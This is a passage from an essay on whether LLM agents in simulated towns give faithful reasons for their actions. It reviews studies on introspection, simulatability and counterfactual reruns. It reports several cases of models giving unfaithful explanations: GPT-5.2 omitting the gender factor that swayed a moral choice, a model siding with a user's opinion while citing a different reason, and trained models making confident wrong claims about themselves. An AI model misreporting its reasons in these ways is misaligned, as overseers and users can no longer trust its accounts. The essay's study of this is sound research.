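Wang could count mistakes because the poker agents wrote down numbers and a rule. A pharmacist agent that says "I'm hungry, but Mrs Moore looked upset, so I'll stay and talk" gives neither. It could have mentioned the same hunger and the same upset customer and then decided to leave for lunch. There is no correct amount of hunger at which a pharmacist should leave an upset customer, so a reader will tend to accept whatever the agent decides.

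Some simulations could provide an approximate standard. In D2A, researchers could count how often the model picks an activity when another was forecast to satisfy the character's desires better, and check whether those picks tend towards one kind of activity, such as wholesome ones like meditation. Such a pick wouldn't prove a mistake, because the character's personality might justify it. But if the picks tended strongly towards the same kind of activity for both lazy and energetic characters, that would suggest the tendency comes from the model.

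Wang suspects that something like this happens to personalities in social simulations, and that agents describe their assigned character correctly but act in a generic, cautious way. There is a small hint of this in the poker data. Telling Haiku to play few hands and play them aggressively barely changed how often it matched the reference action (55.5%, versus 53.1% without the instruction). But that measure doesn't show how aggressively the agent played, so the idea remains a guess.

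The step from decision to act may also be less reliable in a simulated town than in a poker game. When a poker agent writes "call", the program executes it. In Humanoid Agents, a decision to have a snack takes effect only through a second request, which rewrites the plan. If the new plan leaves out the snack, the character doesn't eat, despite having decided to. When asked later, the character might say that it hadn't been hungry after all, although an accurate log of both requests would show that the rewrite dropped the snack.

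Asking for a labelled decision would prevent some parsing errors but make the characters sound less natural. A designer could keep the label out of the visible monologue and have the harness compare it with what the character does next. The comparison would need to allow for changes of mind, because an agent that sets off for the café and stops to help a neighbour hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

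## Explanations given after the action

Suppose a neighbour asks John Lin in the evening why he went to the café at lunchtime. Like Eddy Lin's reply about his walks, John's answer comes from a new prompt that contains memories such as "John walked to the café at 12:45". The model generates a reason from these memories and its general knowledge about people who go to cafés.

If the harness had saved the prompt behind the original choice and added the neighbour's question at the end, the model would process the lunch plan and the words "very hungry" again, and much of the same internal activity would recur. This would help because the model could draw on that activity in its answer, though it might not. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it still had the sum in its prompt, but it described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

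The model's weights normally stay the same when the prompt changes. If the model tends to send hungry characters to the café and bored ones to the library, that tendency is in the weights, and the model may be able to describe it. So when John gives the right reason, his neighbour can't tell whether it came from the record, a good guess or some knowledge of the model's own tendencies.

### How people explain their choices

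People's stated reasons can also fail to match how they decide. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out that people can't say how they just recalled their mother's maiden name, but will readily explain why they took a job. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, rather than by observing their own thinking, so their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

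In one experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had been the same all along, so they didn't know there was a change to explain.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and incomplete, and argues that participants' ideas about what the experimenters wanted could account for the results.

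Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get more direct evidence. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and immediately or later in no more than 26%.

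The rest explained a choice they hadn't made with as much detail, confidence and emotion as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile when the wrong woman wasn't smiling, so they occasionally remembered something about the real choice.

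Researchers could do the same with John by changing "café" to "library" in his memories before the neighbour asks. He would almost certainly explain why he had gone to the library, because the café would no longer appear in his prompt.

### Reporting hidden preferences

To test whether a model knows anything about its own tendencies, researchers need to rule out that it is guessing well. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

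They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ in the same five attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character picks the option with the higher score:

score = Σ_i w_i · o_i

Here w_i is the weight of attribute i, and o_i is how much of that attribute the option has, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +40 for natural light and −70 for quiet, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first has 0.9 of light and 0.2 of quiet, so it scores 36 − 14 = 22. The second has 0.3 of light and 0.8 of quiet, so it scores 12 − 56 = −44. Macbeth chooses the bright, noisy condo, which few people would expect.

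Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and calculated which weights best fitted them. These fitted weights, which show how the models were choosing, correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the characters' preferences.

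Next, they gave the models new pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without having them choose. Each request had its own prompt, so a model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones.

| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences, by a model that never learned them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
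| Hidden preferences, after learning them from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hidden preferences, after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights the model used. That is still much more than in the first row, where the models could rely only on common sense.

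In the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half, so the correlation of about 0.74 doesn't come from memorised answers. After this training, the models' reports accounted for about 55% of the variation. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in similar tests on people is about 0.80.

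The last two rows show whether the skill carries over to preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would pick, based on their own ideas of what each would like. The training improved these reports too. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense is a good guide to ordinary preferences.

The result for the hidden preferences shows that a model can learn from examples alone to choose in a certain way and then partly describe how it chooses, but it doesn't show how the model does this. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may not have examined their own workings. Training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught a model to pick noisy condos for Macbeth and to describe him as someone who dislikes quiet.

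The models also reported general tendencies, not the cause of a particular past choice. A model might accurately report that it gives hunger a lot of weight when it plays a pharmacist, but still be unable to report whether John went to the café on Tuesday because of hunger or because of the lunch plan.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Most choices don't come with known weights. Researchers can still test an explanation by checking whether it helps somebody predict what the model will do in similar situations. The measure is the simulatability gain:

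gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose an observer knows that John went to the café at 12:45 and has to predict what he would do in ten altered versions of that moment. In five, he has just eaten but his plan is unchanged, and in the other five, he is still hungry but his plan schedules lunch for two. If John is only following his plan, he goes to the café in the first five and stays at work in the others.

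Suppose the observer gets six of ten predictions right without an explanation. John then explains, "I was starving." The observer now expects him to stay at work when he has eaten and to leave when he is hungry, and gets all ten wrong. Accuracy falls from 60% to 0%, a gain of −60 percentage points. If John had said that lunch was in his plan, the observer would have got all ten right, a gain of +40 points.

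Because a good observer leaves less room for improvement, researchers also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

For the explanation about the plan, this is 40/40, or 100%.

### The case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanations help predict its answers, for 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short descriptions and made a judgement with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit. They explained each judgement, either before or after giving it. Five models then predicted the 18 models' answers to 7,000 similar cases, which usually differed from the original in one or two details.

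Explanations from all 18 models made the observers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Averaged over the models, the normalised gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men. Its original explanation had left out gender, as GPT-3.5's did when it chose between two nurses.

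When the models judged people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were the most likely to produce misleading explanations, while changes in sex and race made no difference. Leaving out a social bias was not the usual problem. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the details that matter most to the task.

An explanation could also help the observers without containing any self-knowledge. For example, a remark that chest pain suggests heart disease helps to predict the answers of any sensible model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT, that had given the same answer. In every family, the original explanations helped the observers more.

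| Family of models | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The difference is evidence for some self-knowledge, but it is small. An outsider's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit to observers, so most of that benefit probably came from sensible reasoning about the case. In a shorter summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that the self-knowledge need not come from introspection, since a model may have learned some facts about itself during training.

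### Explaining surprising behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, from later in 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real users' messages. An investigating model then edited each message in several ways and sampled new replies to find out what had caused the behaviour.

In one case, familiar input names led the model Gemma 3 27B to misstate what a piece of code does. The code generates random numbers from two inputs called "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range of possible results in 26 of 30 replies. It made this error in 1 of 30 replies after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

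Karvonen and colleagues asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behaviour. Five observer models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. The observers did no better with an explanation than with the original conversation alone.

Both models were then trained to explain themselves, with the investigators' findings about other behaviour as examples. The new explanations improved weak observers' predictions but made strong observers' predictions worse. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and many of these claims were wrong. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation, so the explanations hurt their predictions more than they helped.

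Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because their tasks differed. Mayne's models judged cases with a short list of relevant details, while Karvonen's had to explain mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations. A difference in the observers seems less likely to be the reason, since the untrained explanations didn't help even the weak observers. The selection of behaviours probably matters too, because the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong when a behaviour is unexpected.

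In a simulated town, an agent's explanations may be more useful for routine actions than for surprising ones. John's decision to eat lunch depends on a few known things, such as his hunger, his plan and the time, so his explanation might help about as much as those in Mayne's study. But people mostly ask for explanations when an action surprises them. If John walks into a shop after closing time, his explanation may not help much.

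The order of a list can affect which item a model chooses, even when the model gives another reason. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason in writing and pick two shows from a list of 14 for a story. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 replies, reasoning that it had been a big hit. When they moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. An agent in D2A also chooses from a list, which has three candidate activities. If it chose cooking because that came first, it would probably still explain that it was hungry.

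Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They tested Qwen3-8B on moral questions in which the user had added an opinion, a kind of hint that was not in its training. Before training, it always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model improved much less, recognising the opinion's influence in only 11% of cases, up from none.

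This skill doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true when the roles were reversed. Both models had apparently learned how the target behaves from the examples. Plunkett and colleagues compared their models only with untrained ones, so a second model trained on Macbeth's choices might have reported his weights just as well.

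### Human readers and other kinds of explanation

The observers in these studies were language models, but a simulated town's audience is human. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both human and language-model observers. They used yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and altered them to make follow-up questions. People saw a "robot's" answer to the first question, with and without its explanation, and predicted its answer to the follow-up. They were told to predict what the robot would say, not the correct answer.

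Explanations made people's predictions more accurate, and people's written accounts of how they guessed support this. Model observers also improved. With explanations written after the answer, a weaker observer improved by 31.5 percentage points on average and a stronger one by 15.6. With a chain of thought, the gains were almost the same, at 30.2 and 14.9 points.

Part of these large gains may come from observers being more willing to guess. Without an explanation, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of follow-up question, which is worse than a coin toss. This could be because it often declined to answer and Hong and Roth counted that as a failure.

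In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations of answers to questions about a passage of text. It used three small models and 1,204 pairs of questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted the answers to the second question in each pair. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain for the three models |
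|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's own explanation, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential part of the passage, in a fluent sentence by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A program found the most influential sentence by altering parts of the text and measuring how much the answer changed, a form of counterfactual test. It then put that sentence into a fixed template. The resulting explanation was clumsy, but it helped the observer three to five times as much as the model's own. The more fluent version helped very little, so a better-written explanation isn't necessarily more useful.

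Chain of thought did far better than after-the-fact explanations here but not in the first study, possibly because it often goes through the passage, which may help with any question about it. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chain of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still about three quarters as large as it was for Llama. As in Mayne's study, much of the benefit came from information about the task rather than the particular model.

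### Training for explanations that predict

Developers could reward models for writing explanations that help people predict what the models will do. Hase and Potts (2026) did this for chain of thought in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, so their results concern reasons written before the answer.

Researchers gave a model two versions of a question, one with a hint and one without. A second model read the first model's reasoning for the version with the hint and predicted its answer to the version without. If the prediction was correct, the reasoning counted as faithful. If not, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state that the hint had influenced its answer, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten reasoning. The training also discouraged the model from attributing its answer to a hint that had made no difference.

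In one question, a woman had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. She asked whether this was a big deal and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion but justified its "no" by calling the offence minor. After training, it reasoned that it would normally answer yes, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still tended to agree with her as much as before, but its reasoning now showed why it answered no.

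On one set of questions, the share of influential hints that the second model could detect by reading the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. A score combining the two rates typically improved by about 35 points.

The benefits didn't extend far beyond such hints. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes, such as asking the same question about a different thing. This improved predictions by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other.

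One large model's combined score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. If the same is true of agents in a simulated town, their reasons for not doing something may be especially hard to improve. Park and colleagues sought such reasons when they asked seven characters in Smallville why they had stayed away from the Valentine's party.

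### When a reason becomes a memory

An explanation written after a choice can't have caused that choice, but it can cause the next one if the harness stores it. In the crowd simulation, an agent's stated reason could already influence the memory note it wrote next. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Emotion Alignment Framework for LLM-Empowered Agent in Metaverse Service Ecosystem*, make this part of the design. Their agents are food-delivery riders, and each decision has four steps:

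1. The prompt contains the question, the rider's current state and examples of how people behave when they feel the rider's emotion.
2. If the rider has relevant memories, the harness adds them to the prompt.
3. The model writes a decision and the reason for it.
4. The harness stores both, and the next decision can draw on them. It deletes memories once they are too old.

Ma and colleagues call this self-explanation and tested it separately on three writing tasks. It raised the scores of all six models, for example from 39.5 to 62.8 for ChatGPT on writing dialogue. This suggests that giving reasons and reusing them affects what a model writes later. But the scores measure writing quality, and the harness stores each reason without checking whether it is true.

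Suppose a rider turns down a long trip on Monday because its stamina is low, but the model writes that long trips never pay. On Tuesday the rider is fully rested and is offered another long trip. The prompt now contains Monday's stated reason, and the model turns the trip down and gives the same reason again. If the rider would have accepted the trip without that memory, the explanation is faithful on Tuesday even though it was false on Monday.

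To check this, researchers could delete the reason from the memory, keep the record of Monday's refusal, and rerun Tuesday many times. They would need to keep the refusal because it could influence the model on its own, as a precedent. If the rider then usually accepted, the stored reason would have been a cause.

The same thing can happen in Smallville without any special design, because the harness adds conversations to a character's memories. Eddy tells his father that he takes walks to clear his head. The model may have made this up, but the harness stores it as a memory. When the model plans Eddy's day the next morning, the harness may retrieve that memory, and the model may add a walk to clear his head. A later reflection could conclude that Eddy relies on walks for inspiration and cite his own reply as evidence. If his father asks again, Eddy will give the same reason, which may well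 be true by then.

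## Checking an agent's reasons, and comparing them with a person's

Deleting a rider's stored reason and removing lunch from John's plan are both counterfactual tests. If researchers also count the reasons the agent gives, they can see how well those reasons match what caused its choices.

Suppose that Nora, a simulated baker, is at home at half past twelve. Her harness stores fullness from 0 to 10 and puts it into words as Humanoid Agents does, so a 2 adds "hungry" to the prompt and an 8 adds nothing. The prompt lists two activities, eating lunch and watering the garden. The model writes a monologue and then picks one. To find out whether hunger matters, researchers would take these steps:

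1. Save everything that could affect the next request: Nora's needs, emotions, memories and plan, the time, her surroundings, the wording of the prompt, and the model's version and settings.
2. Make a copy in which her fullness is 8 instead of 2.
3. Run both versions many times, stopping as soon as she has chosen.
4. Compare how often she eats.
5. Count how often her monologue gives hunger as a reason.

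Some simulations already do part of the first step. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of everyday life that freezes the shared world at the start of each time slot and gives every character its own copy to act on. This is meant to stop characters from reacting to events in the same slot, but a rerun needs the same kind of frozen copy.

Changing only one need takes care, because the new value can contradict the agent's memories. If Nora remembers skipping breakfast but her fullness is set to 8, the model may go by the memory. Changing several needs together makes the result hard to interpret. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) tests a household agent from starting states such as "rested and full" and "exhausted and hungry". This can show that the agent adapts to its condition, but either hunger or exhaustion could be the reason.

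*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for single decisions by checking whether the explanation mentions a change that altered the answer. Nora's choices vary from run to run, so researchers have to compare rates across many runs.

### A worked example

These results are invented, with 200 runs for each version of the moment.

| What the researchers change | How often Nora eats | Difference | What her monologues mention |
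|---|---|---|---|
| Fullness, from 2 to 8 | 62%, then 58% | 4 points | Hunger, in 90% of the runs at fullness 2 |
| Place of lunch on the list, from first to last | 75%, then 45% | 30 points | The order, in 2% of runs |

The standard error shows how far a difference is likely to stray by chance:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs for each. For fullness, the standard error is about 5 points, which is more than the difference itself. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 14 points. If it is 4 points, researchers would need around 2,350 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting it.

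Even without that precision, the result shows that when Nora eats and mentions hunger, hunger usually made no difference to her choice. She eats in 124 runs at fullness 2 and in 116 at fullness 8. Assuming that hunger never puts her off food, about 8 of the 124 meals depended on it, or 27 at the top of the plausible range. She mentions hunger in 180 of the 200 runs at fullness 2. Only 76 of those runs had no meal, so she must have mentioned it in at least 104 of the 124 runs in which she ate.

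Hunger could still be a backup cause if Nora's plan also includes lunch at half past twelve and either hunger or the plan is enough to make her eat. Researchers could check this by removing lunch from the plan in both versions. If she then ate much more often at fullness 2 than at 8, "I was hungry" would be incomplete rather than false.

If she mentioned hunger in only 5% of her monologues at fullness 8, her words would reflect the prompt, though her choices mostly did not. If she mentioned it in 85%, she would be writing what people usually write at lunchtime.

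The order of the list is no reason to eat or not to eat, so it is a useful comparison. Its effect of 30 points is more than six times the standard error. With lunch at the top she eats in 150 runs, and about 60 of those meals would not have happened with lunch at the bottom. She mentions the order in 4 runs out of 200. This time the explanation is unfaithful because it omits a major cause. A reader can't notice the omission, because "I'm hungry, so I'll have lunch" gives no sign that there was a list.

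The two failures can occur together in a real model. In a medical question from Matton and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had little effect on its answer (0.07 on their measure), but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32). Matton and colleagues took 50 answers per question and pooled the estimates across similar questions. Pooling would also reduce the number of runs needed for an agent like Nora.

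Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, also found order effects as large as Nora's. When two small OpenAI models chose between software tools with identical descriptions, the top tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second tool more often. The order effect is harmless when the tools are identical, but it persisted when the descriptions differed and neither tool was better. For the smaller OpenAI model, it disappeared when one tool covered the wrong region or language. Order may therefore matter most when there is no other reason to choose one option, and researchers could test whether it affects Nora's choices less when she is "extremely hungry".

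In the hunger test, lunch should come first in half of the runs and last in the other half, and researchers should report the two halves separately. If an agent chooses lunch 75% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes last, the 60% average looks like a mild preference for lunch. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn that balancing the order can make a bias towards the first option look like indifference.

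Their experiments on AI shoppers also had a problem that would affect tests of hunger. Six kinds of sales message each won at least 95% of trials, so they all looked equally strong. The researchers then raised the price of the advertised product until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If Nora ate in 98% of runs at both levels of fullness, the test could miss a real effect of hunger. To avoid this, researchers could make the garden more urgent, for example by adding that the tomatoes are wilting, until she eats about half the time, and then change her fullness.

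### Designs that make reasons easier to check

A designer can save researchers much of this work, though every option has a cost.

Researchers can ask the model to fill in a form with separate fields for the activity and the need behind it, then count the reasons without interpreting prose. Wang's poker agents seldom acted against a labelled decision. The order of the fields also matters, because reasoning written after a score can't influence it. The sample answer in Yan and colleagues' prompt for estimating a character's need for company puts the score first.

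However, asking a model for its reason first can change its choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer a survey about affordable housing as different kinds of residents. The table shows how often the models' answers when they gave a reason first differed from their answers when asked only for a choice.

| Model | Reason after the choice | Reason before the choice |
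|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Some answers would have changed on any rerun, which may explain much of Phi's first figure. But asking for a reason clearly changed Qwen's and Gemma's answers. A designer who adds a reason field to make Nora easier to check may therefore be checking an agent that behaves differently from the original.

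Researchers can also log the scores behind a choice. In *CitySim* (2025), a simulated city, the harness scores each character's hunger, energy, safety and social connection from 0 to 1 and lowers the scores over time. When needs fall below their thresholds, a rule picks the dominant one, with hunger ahead of safety, tiredness and company, and the harness stores it as plain text. If a character says it left the office because it was hungry, researchers can check whether hunger was the dominant need then.

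We can't tell from the log what the language model did with that information. The rule also adds assumptions to the record. That ranking classifies a slightly hungry and desperately lonely character as hungry, regardless of how the two needs would have affected the model's choice.

If the scores also determine the choice, the harness can generate the reason from them, as it could for a character in The Sims. This is the surest way to get a faithful explanation, but it makes the characters repetitive and removes much of what the language model was meant to add. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that agents can become "narrative wrappers" around rules written in advance. If the model makes the final choice, as in D2A, a reason generated from the scores may be no more faithful than a monologue.

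The last option is to control the randomness with a random seed, a starting number that makes a program produce the same sequence of random draws each time. If the hungry and full versions of Nora get the same draws, researchers can compare them in pairs. Suppose, in another invented result, that the two versions choose the same activity in 184 of 200 pairs. In 12 pairs only the hungry Nora eats, and in 4 only the full one does. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error falls from about 5 points to 2.

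*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that using the same seed fails to match the draws when the two texts have different numbers of tokens. If the hungry monologue is three tokens longer, the draw that picks the activity in one run may pick some earlier word in the other. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a way to make two models use the same random values at each token. This requires control over how the model draws its tokens, which people using a company's model over the internet often don't have.

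A single seed also shows only one way a moment could go, so researchers still need to run many seeds. And the harness may make random draws of its own. In the simulation by Gong and colleagues, the model writes several versions of an action, with outcomes from good to bad, and the harness picks one at random. They added this step because the models kept choosing success. If a simulated scientist's experiment fails and she blames the equipment, the actual cause may be the harness's random draw.

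### True of the program, or typical of people

All these checks test whether Nora's reasons are true of the program that runs her. A social scientist may care more about whether a real baker would have had the same reasons. An explanation can pass either test without passing the other, and *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) separates the two. It calls a simulation representationally adequate if an agent's reasoning matches what members of the simulated population would say in that situation.

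| | A person might well say this | A person would hardly say this |
|---|---|---|
| It names what caused the choice | Nora says she went to bed because she was tired, and she goes far less often when the prompt doesn't describe her as tired | Nora says she ate because lunch came first on the list |
| It doesn't name what caused the choice | Nora says she ate because she was hungry, though hunger had almost no effect | Nora says she ate because her battery was low, though the program doesn't simulate a battery |

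Rerunning the simulation can show whether an agent's stated reason caused its decision, but we need evidence from people to tell whether that reason is typical of them. Of the four remarks, the false one about hunger is the most likely to mislead because it sounds right, whereas the true one about the list would sound like a bug.

The reasons people give may also differ from what influences their choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when people and models chose independently from a list, the order influenced people more than it influenced most models. People might therefore share both Nora's bias towards the first option and her failure to mention it.

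In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) compared simulated reasons with real ones. They had 94 women in India rate three sunscreens and write down why they would or wouldn't buy each. They sorted the reasons into seven groups, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence, and marked each as counting for the product, against it or not at all. These reasons made it easier to predict the women's ratings.

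Language models then simulated each woman without seeing her reasons or ratings for the product being judged. The simulated reasons often sounded plausible but frequently repeated selling points from the product description instead of matching what had attracted the woman or put her off. Nora does something similar when she repeats the word "hungry" from her prompt.

The women wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, so those reasons may partly be justifications. Pandey and Jajoo acknowledge this and don't treat the reasons as proven causes. The study therefore shows that the models missed what people say about their choices, which isn't necessarily what drove those choices.

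### Three arguments that behaviour is not enough

Li and colleagues propose giving simulated agents an explicit structure of beliefs. In their design, GenMinds, a language model interviews people and turns their answers into a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. One person might say that openness about how cameras are used reduces concern about privacy. In the paper's illustration, setting openness to "high" lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and of opposition to surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. An agent with this graph could explain its change of mind by pointing to the arrows. Li and colleagues also propose a benchmark, RECAP, which would compare an agent's graph with people's and check that its beliefs change sensibly when circumstances change.

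They consider the objection that people also make up reasons afterwards, so an agent that does so is only being realistic. They reply that human justifications, however flawed, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes, whereas a language model's justifications have no such basis. This overstates the contrast, since the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could partly report the weights behind their own choices. The proposal also aims for reasoning that is both human-like and traceable, but a graph can provide one without the other. If a language model reads the graph and then writes the agent's opinion, researchers still have to test whether the arrows affected that opinion.

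Kim and Boggust start from the fact that people can do the same thing for different reasons. One pregnant woman misses an automated health call because she shares a phone with her family, and another because she distrusts the caller. A simulation could reproduce the number of missed calls with either reason, but a health service would need a different remedy for each. Some reasons never lead to an action. A teenager who writes a post, worries about who will see it and deletes it leaves the same record as one who never thought of posting.

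They recommend that researchers keep the situation, the reasoning and the action together, and check the reasoning with people from the group concerned. Teenagers, for example, could point out reasons that no real teenager would have. But bakers could accept Nora's "I was hungry" as realistic even if it wasn't why she acted. Kim and Boggust warn that if the reasoning is unfaithful, researchers learn only about the agent's rationalisation from the comparison. They suggest editing individual reasons to see whether the action changes.

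Li and Tao focus more on the setup around agents than on what the agents write. They argue that developers mostly build and judge agents for plausible behaviour, whereas a scientific simulation has to respond to the right causes and ignore irrelevant details. Who sees which information, who acts first and how the harness presents the options can all affect the result. Nora's list is an example. If two simulated towns differed only in whether lunch came first or last on the residents' lists, a researcher who overlooked this might attribute the difference in eating habits to the residents' personalities.

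Their remedies include changing one part of the simulation at a time, adding changes that should have no effect, and reporting the spread of results over many seeds. They also address the worry that explicit rules make a simulation rigid. They say that leaving the rules out moves the assumptions into prompts and schedules, where they are harder to see. This seems right, and it applies to reasons as well as results. For example, a designer who lets the model choose lunch still decides the order in which the options are listed.

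All three are position papers. They argue for better tests but don't report results from applying them to agents in daily life.

### When matching behaviour is enough

Many uses of simulated agents don't require their stated reasons to be true. In a game, Nora only needs to be good company. In a forecast of lunchtime traffic, her reasons for staying at home don't matter, provided that simulated bakers stay at home as often as real ones and nothing important changes. Kim and Boggust accept this for simulations used purely for prediction.

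*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) adds early-stage research to the uses for simulated participants. Social scientists can run a planned experiment on simulated participants to find confusing instructions, get an idea of the likely result and choose between designs. They then run the real study on people, which will expose most of the simulation's mistakes.

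Hullman and colleagues don't think a good match in earlier studies justifies replacing people with simulations when the aim is to confirm a hypothesis. They cite a comparison of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But depending on the model, the simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. For estimating averages and treatment effects, Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine simulated answers with some from real people and correct statistically for the difference. This method doesn't need faithful explanations to give valid estimates, as long as its assumptions hold.

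The match also has to be close enough for the purpose. People in the survey that Cai and colleagues used supported affordable housing less when it was an eighth of a mile away than when it was two miles away. On a four-point scale, this drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. Qwen's answers gave a similar difference of 0.242. But among Republicans the difference was 0.335 for people and 0.044 for Qwen, and among Independents it was 0.326 and 0.500, so the errors partly cancelled out. A planner who needed only the overall difference could have used Qwen's, but one who wanted to know which voters to talk to would have been misled. Comparing behaviour by party was enough to find this problem, without looking at any reasons.

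Half of the test on Nora looks only at behaviour, as someone who thinks behaviour is enough could point out. The reruns show what influences her decisions without relying on anything she says. If researchers can rerun the exact change they want to test, they don't need her explanation. They need it to be faithful when they use it to predict the effect of a change they haven't run, such as a later lunch break at John's pharmacy.
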